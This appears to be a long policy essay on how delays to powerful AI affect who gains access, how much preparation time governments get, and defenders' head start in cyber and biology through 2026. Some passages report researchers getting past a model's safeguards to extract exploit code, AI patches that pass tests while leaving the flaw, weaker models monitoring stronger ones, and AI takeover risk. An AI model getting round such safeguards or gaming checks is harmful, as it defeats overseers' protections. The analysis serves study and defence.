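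Companies might respond to a cap by moving people from large training runs to algorithms, which would make costs fall even faster. AI Impacts doubts this, since a company that could easily make more algorithmic progress would presumably be doing so already. That may change once AI does much of the research. If AI workers raised the yearly algorithmic gain to tenfold, the cost of the capability would fall within the $1 billion cap in two years.

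Making computing power more expensive affects developers more evenly. If a tax or a shortage made every training run cost ten times as much, each developer would have to wait another 1.3 years for the cost to fall back to what it can afford. Richer developers would still arrive first, by the same margin. AI Impacts also gives higher computing costs and slower sharing of ideas as examples of delays that don't create an overhang.

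A delay is most likely to spread a capability widely when everyone is missing a single idea. Suppose AGI needs an insight that nobody has yet, and that training it with that insight would cost a company $10 billion today. If nobody finds the insight for ten years and chips improve 1.4-fold a year, the training will then cost about $350 million, even without better algorithms. Many more companies could afford that. The discoverer would be the only one able to build AGI until the idea leaked or someone else had it too.

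### Arrival in 2027, 2035 or 2045

Forethought asks a similar question about countries in its note on the full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Two researchers, identified in the note as Mia and Will, estimated how likely each country is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate everyone else.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | One of today's leading US companies | Probably the US, but possibly China | US and China about equally likely |
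| US gains a decisive advantage (Mia) | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| China gains a decisive advantage (Mia) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Any country gains a decisive advantage (Will) | 90% | 75% | 60% |

China's chances improve with time mainly because the United States and its allies now control the supply of advanced chips, and by 2035 China may be able to make its own. A later takeoff would also depend more on how quickly a country can build chip factories, and China may be better at that. Even if the United States still leads in 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leading companies.

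The two researchers disagree about whether waiting spreads power between countries. Will thinks waiting makes it much less likely that any country dominates. Mia's figures add up to a 95% chance that one of the two countries dominates in the 2027 scenario and 85% in both later ones, so in her view a long delay mainly changes which country dominates.

Forethought weakly expects the wider spread of earlier AI to be good on balance, despite the added misinformation and biological risk. Governments might make better decisions with it, and citizens might use it to find policies they can agree on.

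The case for this view is stronger when people use a model under supervision than when they possess it. A government department can get most of the benefit from a model that runs on a company's servers, but someone who wants to make a weapon gains much more from having the weights. So a delay could be good if it leads many people to use supervised AI, but bad if it leads many to possess the most dangerous models.

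Mia and Will then estimated how good the future would be in each scenario, assuming AI doesn't take over. They multiplied four probabilities. A result of 1 would mean that a nearly ideal future was certain.

| | Mia: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Will: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
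| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| They do not lose or lock in their values too early, and can cooperate with others | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| **Value of the future** | **0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14** | **0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043** |

Mia and Will both rank 2035 first, even though Mia's values are three to five times as high as Will's. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but this doesn't change the order.

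In the first row, the middle date does best because an early arrival is more sudden and a very late one makes Chinese dominance more likely. Mia puts the chance of a takeover by a tiny group at 22% if the United States dominates in 2027, and at about 50% if China dominates at any date. Weighting these by each country's chance of dominating in 2027 gives 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, most of it from the United States. By 2045, the risk given American dominance falls to 7%, because takeoff is slower and people are better prepared. The total is 0.35 × 0.07 + 0.50 × 0.50, or about 27%, almost all of it from China.

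The spread of dangerous capabilities matters surprisingly little in these estimates. The row for other catastrophes includes both it and war, and changes by only two or three percentage points over eighteen years. Mia's explanation is that a longer wait gives more people more years to make a biological weapon, but also gives governments more time to prepare. Someone who thinks such weapons are much more likely would rank 2045 even lower, and might prefer 2027 to 2035.

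The ranking deserves little weight. Forethought describes many of the numbers as "illegible guesses", and says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. The researchers had expected longer timelines to look better until they thought harder about China. They also left out the chance of an AI takeover, which they think is higher if AGI comes soon, so their figures can't show which date is safest overall. The figures do show that a later arrival can go worse despite better preparation, if the wrong people are leading by then.

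### Which delays widen access?

| Cause of the delay | Holders when the capability first appears | When small groups can afford to train it |
|---|---|---|
| The leader slows and followers copy it | No more than before | Later |
| The leader slows and followers do their own research | More, if the head start disappears | No later |
| A cap on spending while costs keep falling | Potentially everyone who can spend up to the cap | No later |
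| Slower algorithmic progress everywhere | No more than before | Much later |
| More expensive computing power for everyone | About as many as before | Later |
| Everybody lacks one idea | Possibly many more | Soon after the idea gets out, if costs are low by then |

None of these delays gives small groups a capability any earlier, unless having more developers makes open release more likely. The usual harm is losing the period when only one or two developers have the capability. That loss is serious if they would have used the period to warn others and build defences, and much smaller if they would have kept quiet or released the model straight away.

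If only AGI is delayed, more people will also have had models that help with hacking or biology, and for longer, by the time AGI arrives, as in the power-grid example. Slower algorithmic progress delays those narrower abilities too.

A delay can also be designed to widen access. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the AI Futures Project's plan for a delay until 2040, under which companies in several countries would reach comparable levels of capability.

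## What is lost when powerful AI arrives quickly?

If powerful AI arrives in 2027, it will come before any US state requires independent safety audits, and probably before the European Union's postponed rules for high-risk AI take effect. Researchers would also lose time, but AI can help them work faster, while it can do little to speed up legislation or treaty negotiations.

### How long does preparation take?

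Preparing means researching how to make AI safe and how to monitor it, passing laws, training people to inspect AI companies, and reaching agreements between countries.

Nobody knows how long the research will take, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. More years bring more people and money. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which has long funded and staffed much of the field, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety by then, because it takes time to start projects and train researchers.

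Laws take time to pass and then more time to apply. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that the US Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". States have been quicker than Congress or the EU:

| Duty | Became law | Applies from | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: large developers file disclosure statements | March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | About 9 months |
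| Illinois: large developers file disclosure statements | July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 6 months |
| Illinois: large developers publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors | July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 18 months |
| EU: duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as some biometric systems | August 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 40 months |
| EU: duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2024 | 2 August 2028 | 48 months |

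The starting dates are in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the state's RAISE Act; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*; and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

New York added its disclosure duty by amending the RAISE Act. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 but considered it too vague for the broad duties it imposed, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois passed its act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

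Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, by then Illinois will have a list of large developers, and companies will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but no audits will have been required. The state's first report on AI safety is due by January 2029. If AGI instead arrives around 2050, as slower forecasts suggest, auditors will have had more than twenty years of practice.

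The EU's duties matter less for preventing catastrophes, since they mostly concern problems such as bias, unreliability and weak security in particular uses of AI. They are better evidence of how slowly institutions form. Companies originally had two years, until August 2026, to prepare for most of these duties. But the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The EU therefore postponed the duties by 16 months for high-risk uses and by a year for products. Even after the new dates, companies can keep selling a system that was already on the market unless they significantly change its design.

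Inspectors need expertise as well as legal powers. Illinois requires auditors to have no financial interest in the company and to have worked with experts in frontier-model safety. Such people are probably scarce, and each assessment can be slow. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

International agreements may take the longest. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after the first atomic bombs. An AI treaty would be easier to negotiate if China had a strong AI safety community, but Forethought expects that building that community will probably take a long time.

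### Why early arrival tends to mean fast takeoff

The conditions that would make AGI arrive early would also tend to make takeoff fast, leaving governments less time to finish their preparations during takeoff. If each improvement in AI is easy to find, AGI will arrive sooner and then improve faster. Forethought adds that AI can speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. Software improves fastest and will probably be automated first, so an early takeoff would rely mainly on software, while a later one would depend more on factories, which take years to build.

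*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) finds the same link between early arrival and fast progress in a computer model run many times with different assumptions. One of its measures is how long each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes compared with the previous one, if AI improves only at choosing and interpreting experiments. In 17% of all runs, each doubling took at most about 70% as long as the one before, which is at least as aggressive as the group's earlier *AI 2027* model. The share was 35% among runs in which AI mastered coding in 2027.

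If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, five doublings take 11 months. In the model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, and five doublings take 30 months. Extra computing power would shorten both periods.

The model is weak evidence for the link because its makers partly built the link in, by assuming that if AI gets better at coding quickly, it will also tend to get better at research quickly. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, isn't sure the link is real. He suspects a late takeoff could be extremely fast because so much computing power will have accumulated by then.

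A further objection is that gradual takeoff should make AGI arrive earlier, presumably because useful early AI helps people build the next version. *Gradual take off implies shorter timelines* argues that this holds for any given difficulty of AGI, which is compatible with Forethought's argument. Suppose easy AGI arrives in 2028 after a gradual takeoff or 2029 after a sudden one, and hard AGI arrives in 2040 or 2045, respectively. Gradual takeoff brings the date forward in both cases. But if easy AGI usually comes suddenly and hard AGI usually comes gradually, early arrivals will still usually be sudden and late ones gradual.

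This limits what deliberately delaying AGI can achieve. If early arrival is correlated with fast takeoff because AGI is easy to build, delaying it doesn't make it harder. Governments would have more time before takeoff, but it could be just as fast.

### What a fast takeoff takes away

A slow takeoff gives institutions warning of a problem before they need a solution. Forethought thinks this helps most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming, such as pandemics and great-power war.

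A fast takeoff leaves very little time for new laws to take effect. In December 2025, Eli Lifland put a 30% chance on AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence in under a year, and 60% on under three years. The EU is giving companies at least 40 months' notice of its rules for high-risk AI systems. If a government waited until AI had fully automated coding to pass a law with the same notice, then by Lifland's estimates there would be at least a 60% chance that superintelligence would arrive before the law applied.

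Regular inspections also become less useful. Illinois's act requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. If takeoff lasted six months, the state might get two summaries, and the whole takeoff could happen between annual audits.

The other loss is help from weaker AI. Forethought argues that the most viable ways of preventing an AI takeover use weaker, already trusted models to constrain stronger ones. The weaker models can monitor the stronger ones, help train them, protect important computer systems and do safety research. An older model can still understand most of what a new one does if the new one is only slightly better, but it may miss a great deal after a large jump in ability.

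Safety researchers may recover some of the lost time. If trustworthy AI let them do ten months' work in one, they could do five years of research during a six-month takeoff. However, some experiments would still take as long as before, and researchers would first have to establish that the AI was trustworthy. Elected officials would still have only six months. On Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra makes a similar point about society as a whole. She would welcome slower AI if it gave people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with the technology of 2200.

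### Do more years bring proportionally more preparation?

The EU's experience suggests that extra time might not be enough. Two years' notice should have been enough to write the standards, but it wasn't.

People also tend to act only once they can see a danger. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments did not reach an international agreement to limit those gases until 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole over Antarctica.

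Amodei describes the same problem with AI. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might eventually be able to make biological weapons, but didn't know exactly what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. Most policymakers saw little reason to regulate something that looked like the latest consumer app. Amodei thinks laws written then could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the main dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. He believes the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview made the danger undeniable in 2026, and that binding rules are now needed. In June, he worried that governments' early actions were still at least a year behind.

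This account is convenient for a company that would have had to obey the earlier laws. Still, early rules can miss their target. Illinois's act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the later stages of training. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer.

Governments can move faster once people are being harmed. In response to the spread of "nudification" apps, the EU's amendment added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the original proposal to November 2025. The amendment was in force eight months later. But a ban on one clearly harmful product is much easier to write than a safety standard for general-purpose AI.

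Preparation time may be most valuable between the first convincing demonstration of danger and the arrival of AGI. If Amodei is right that Mythos Preview was that demonstration, this period began in April 2026 and will last less than two years if AGI arrives in 2027, or more than eight if it arrives in 2035. On this view, a later arrival helps a lot if weaker AI keeps making the danger visible, but much less if AI seems harmless in the meantime.

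Some early preparation may also become obsolete if AGI comes late. Late AGI is more likely to come from a different method, and safety techniques for today's models may not work on it. Today's models learn from human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values. Forethought suggests this may make them unusually safe compared with, for example, AI that learned from scratch to win strategy games.

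### Does faster progress now slow progress later?

Some researchers have argued that speeding up AI progress now brings AGI forward by less than it seems to, because it partly slows progress later. AI also depends on investment, new chips, trained staff and finished products, which take time to catch up. A company that finds an easy improvement early can't find it again later. One guess is that advancing today's AI by a year would bring AGI forward by only half a year.

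Suppose that at the start of 2027, the first model good enough for realistic safety experiments is two years away and AGI is six years away. Researchers then have two years without such a model and four years with one. If a burst of progress brings the model forward by a year and AGI by half a year, they have one year without the model, a year less than before, and four and a half years with it, half a year more than before.

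If a late year is worth *v* times as much as an early one, the net change, measured in early years, is

−1 + 0.5*v*

The burst does harm if *v* is below 2 and helps if *v* is above 2. A late year could well be worth more than two early ones, partly because companies and governments spend more on safety as the danger gets closer. One proponent thought that most early safety work was less than a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe. With *v* at 10, total preparation in this example rises about 10%, from the equivalent of 42 early years to 46. But the same person thought in 2023 that faster progress was probably harmful by then, because a few pieces of early work matter a lot and the danger might already be close.

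Critics replied that if GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not made large language models so popular, developers might have settled on a safer kind of AI. On this view, an early burst of progress can lock in a dangerous method, rather than just hasten something inevitable. Others noted that past attempts to raise awareness of AI risk had arguably encouraged some people to build AI faster.

Another reply came from AI Impacts, whose historical data on AI and other technologies did not seem to show slower progress after large advances. If the same is true of AI now, a year's worth of extra progress brings AGI forward by a full year, and researchers lose early time without gaining any late time. But the analysis was preliminary and unpublished, and it used a small dataset and no rigorous statistics.

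The argument is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023. It assumes that slow human activities hold AI back after a burst of progress. If AI is now doing a growing share of AI research, a better model may make later progress faster. In the example, if AGI arrived a year and a half sooner, researchers would lose a year of work without the model and half a year of work with it.

The valuable late months before powerful AI may also have already begun. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and that he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is right, speeding up now to get more of the valuable months later makes no sense, because the current months are already among them.

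### What can start before the capability exists?

| Preparation | Can start now | Has to wait for the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Train researchers, plan around techniques that already work, and test monitoring on weaker models | Find the new model's own flaws, and use it to help with research |
| Laws | Require companies to disclose tests and report incidents, and give officials the power to block unsafe releases | Write detailed rules for a danger whose form is still unclear |
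| Inspection | Hire and train inspectors, and arrange access to companies | Test the new model |
| International agreements | Build contacts between countries and work out how to verify limits | Set limits that depend on what the new model can do |

Defenders also need a new model to find some software flaws, so they have to wait for it, but they can arrange early access in advance.

Much of the work done before takeoff is valuable because it lets people use the time during takeoff well. An agency that already has trained inspectors and the right to enter a company can test a dangerous model as soon as it exists, while one that only starts hiring then may spend the whole takeoff recruiting. New drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through US and European regulators. Amodei wants those regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place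 of some slow experiments, so that they can use the simulations as soon as they work.

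## How much time have defenders had in hacking and biology?

In hacking, defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview had about seven months before the public could download a model of similar ability. They found an enormous number of software flaws, but the public record shows far more flaws reported than fixed. In biology, AI matched human experts on a written test in April 2025, and the main defences take years to build.

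### From April to November

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that less careful actors might soon have the same ability. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic let eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use the model, along with more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

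The model had already found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Months since Mythos Preview |
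|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected defenders | 0 |
| 30 April | AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can complete the same simulated attack on a company | 0.8 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected defenders | 2.1 |
| 12 June | The US government restricts both models | 2.2 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | 2.8 |
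| Mid-August | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 | 4.3 |
| November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 in AISI's tests | About 7 |

Defenders had a head start of four to seven months over criminals who needed a model that would not refuse dangerous requests and whose developer could not close their accounts. The many partners who used Mythos Preview before its announcement had several weeks more. These criminals had to wait until August if GLM-5.3 was good enough for them, or until November if it wasn't. Early in May, Axios wrote that the head start was disappearing faster than expected, because GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.5 did not meet these criminals' needs, because OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts.

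### Nineteen days without the newest models

The US government's order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and argues that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

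Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including one from Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic badly wanted its product back on sale, so it is not a neutral source. But if its tests were right, the order withheld nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

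The order did keep Mythos 5 from defenders. Some American organisations got approval to use it again after two weeks, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners at the end of June. The lost access probably did little harm, because the order did not cover Mythos Preview, which was only slightly weaker. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

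Defenders lost more time to the safeguards. Fable 5 blocks many requests to look for vulnerabilities, because attackers and defenders would make the same requests. After the order, Anthropic added a filter that stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding work. On 6 October, the company expanded its programme for verified security professionals, who can apply for fewer restrictions. A team that first got access that day had less than two months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

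### Thousands of reports, hundreds of repairs

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The totals on 2 November were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
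| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in May. That month, Coopersmith (2026) relayed the first totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by then, and maintainers had patched 97.

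The first bottleneck is human review. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that models had found over 29,000 possible flaws and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Less than four weeks later, the models had found almost 9,000 more, and people had reviewed perhaps 400 more. Anthropic can skip outside review and send findings straight to maintainers, as it has done with 3,225 of them, but then the maintainers must check them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service were not vulnerabilities.

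The curl figure comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes because it uses the individual entries that Anthropic has marked as fixed, not the total at the top of the page. It found the same mismatch in September, when 202 entries were marked as fixed but the total was 421. Over the next eight weeks or so, maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws by VulnCheck's count, compared with 208 by Anthropic's total.

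Even at the higher figure of 208 flaws every eight weeks, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the other 4,458 that Anthropic has reported. Some of those reports will turn out to be wrong or unimportant, which reduces the backlog. But the count excludes flaws that reviewers have confirmed and Anthropic has not yet had time to report, as well as the tens of thousands still waiting for review. An open-weight model that can find the same flaws is only months behind.

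AI could also write the patches, but its patches were unreliable in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious, complicated vulnerabilities. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without also changing how the program behaved. They often blocked one route and missed others, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Newer models may write better patches, but a patch protects only the people who install it.

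### Large companies patch faster

The ledger leaves out much of what defenders have done. In *Glasswing*, a German analysis of VulnCheck's figures, Cornelißen (2026) points out that if Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw in its own products, the fix never appears in the ledger. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, and that Microsoft credited language models for the volume.

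Other companies show a similar jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that frontier models did a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks.

People had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited vulnerabilities has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400 so far in 2026.

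Some of that increase may come from better detection of attacks. The count also gives a vulnerability that criminals use once the same weight as one they use to shut down a hospital. The flaws that Anthropic found look less dangerous than average. VulnCheck traced 442 recorded vulnerabilities to the company and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. This may be because the head start worked as intended and maintainers fixed many of the flaws before attackers learned of them.

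### Was Mythos as dangerous as people feared?

According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was a big advance at exploiting vulnerabilities, but not clearly at finding them. On an index of about fifteen hacking tests, mostly of exploitation, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausibly three to 13). If the trend had held, frontier models would have reached this level around November, the same month an equally capable open-weight model became available. The jump gave the world an earlier warning but also brought the danger forward.

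The case for a jump in the ability to find flaws is weaker. The number of recorded vulnerabilities rose as Anthropic began paying for up to $100 million worth of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. When Mythos searched curl, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools.

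Mythos seems better at proving that a flaw is real, because it can write a working exploit. Epoch AI therefore thinks Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. These are valuable when human review is the bottleneck.

Other sceptics argue that Mythos makes hacking cheaper rather than making new attacks possible. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* suggests that the leading intelligence services have probably had similar abilities for years. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), an unnamed source says that Mythos finds more than older models, even with less detailed instructions. The sceptics' argument is a good reason not to expect Mythos to transform what Russia or China can do, but it is less reassuring about small criminal groups, because they are the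 ones that lacked the money and expertise.

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, warned in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. He later said in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on whether people had exaggerated its abilities.

### Black October

In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed.

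A series of critical vulnerability disclosures then followed, which people called "Black October". They included PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a service where companies store and develop their code. Reported hacks also increased, and at the end of the month the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still mostly defended his earlier argument, but he admitted he was nervous and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word. He now expects an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry has to change how it works.

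Black October is poor evidence for either side. A disclosure means that somebody found a flaw and reported it, so many disclosures may mean that defenders are doing well. Lambert similarly thinks that reports of overstretched emergency security teams look like signs of the system working. He also notes that cryptocurrency companies were suffering large thefts long before these models existed. To blame open-weight models, one would have to show that attackers used them and could not have succeeded without them.

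A month without a visible disaster was too short a test of GLM-5.3. Criminals need time to learn a new tool, and victims may not discover an intrusion for months. Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal with the same exploit would still have to lure people to the site and profit from the stolen files. Those steps slow attackers down, though AI can help with some of them.

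### Keeping a method secret while the systems change

The most recent case involves cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves that software updates are genuine. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They told the US government first, did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and Britain's cybersecurity agency agreed.

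Defenders were lucky to have a replacement ready. The US government had published new cryptographic standards in 2024, after eight years of work, because it feared that future quantum computers would break the old methods. The two companies say the weaknesses do not affect the new standards, and both now plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027.

The secret may not last much longer than that. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third probably could too. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind in this kind of mathematics, as they are in hacking, then between April and July 2027 one could find the same weaknesses. The actual date is probably later, because the lag is counted from release and Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models. But banks, governments and makers of old equipment will generally take longer to switch than two AI companies.

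The companies are also trying to stop others from repeating the work with their models. Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic announced it would block all customers from using Claude to break encryption, after reports that the National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to restrict such research. This will slow down people who depend on Claude, but it can't stop someone with an open-weight model. It may also prevent independent researchers from checking which other systems are weak.

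Secrecy is more useful here than it was with Mythos. Glasswing's defenders had to find thousands of flaws before they could fix them. Most organisations can replace a vulnerable cryptographic algorithm without understanding its weakness, so the companies can warn everyone without explaining the attack. But if any of the weaknesses affect encryption, switching algorithms will not protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

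### Does AI help a novice in the laboratory?

OpenAI's o3 matched expert virologists on written laboratory advice in April 2025. If the rough guess of a six-month lag holds in biology, people have been able to download a model that gives similar advice since around October 2025.

Good advice from AI does not necessarily make a novice competent at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted basic laboratory tasks relevant to virology, some with AI and the rest with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the others. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

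This trial is better evidence than a written test because it measures what people actually did. But so few people in either group succeeded that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. The trial does show that physical skill was still a serious obstacle then, but a government shouldn't assume it will remain one, especially for people who already have some training.

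Pan and Cheng were already more worried in April 2025. Their paper, *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argued that a cheap open-weight model such as DeepSeek's would be "the perfect assistant" for a terrorist seeking weapons of mass destruction. The trial suggests they exaggerated. Their point that developers can't supervise downloaded models is stronger. International inspectors can't help much either, because their institutions have little AI expertise and many of these institutions can act only if nearly every country agrees.

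The two writers propose taxing AI products according to how much they could contribute to such weapons, and spending the money on detection and prevention. They note that a UN Security Council resolution already obliges every country to keep these weapons from terrorists, which governments could build on. But their suggested first step at the UN is a group of experts to define and study the problem, so a working tax would probably be years away.

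### Biological defences take years

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The US government first published voluntary guidance on this screening in 2010. In 2024 it decided to require federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen their orders, but a new administration ordered the rule rewritten in May 2025, before it had taken full effect. After fifteen years, screening in the US was still largely voluntary, even though most of the necessary technology existed.

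Disease surveillance has also tended to follow emergencies. The United States launched its national wastewater monitoring system in September 2020, about nine months after the first reports of COVID-19. Such systems mostly look for known diseases. Detecting an unfamiliar virus requires much more sequencing, and people who can decide quickly whether a strange result indicates an outbreak.

Vaccines can be faster. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public eleven months later. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years. But COVID-19 vaccines benefited from decades of research on related viruses and new production methods, and most people in the world had to wait until 2021 or later. An international effort now aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, but nobody has done it yet.

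In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic fell from 1.5% to 0.4% if governments required DNA screening and the most capable models stayed closed, with strong protection against misuse. Open-weight releases could remove the safeguards on models within months, while the record on DNA screening suggests that mandatory screening could take much longer to introduce.

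A lag of four to seven months is long enough to fix most serious flaws in software that a company actively maintains. A browser maker can write a patch in days and send it to most users automatically, but a hospital may leave the same flaw open for years because it can't afford new equipment or can't risk switching off a machine that patients need. Much of the delay in software is therefore avoidable with more money and staff.

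In biology, the same lag is shorter than the time it took to develop the fastest vaccine in history. Scientists also can't start making a vaccine when a dangerous model appears, because they don't yet know which virus to target. The useful work before an attack is more general, such as screening DNA orders, watching for unfamiliar diseases, stockpiling protective equipment and keeping vaccine factories ready. Governments have to start this work years before they know whether anyone will use AI to make a weapon.

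## Is it better to restrict access or to prepare for its spread?

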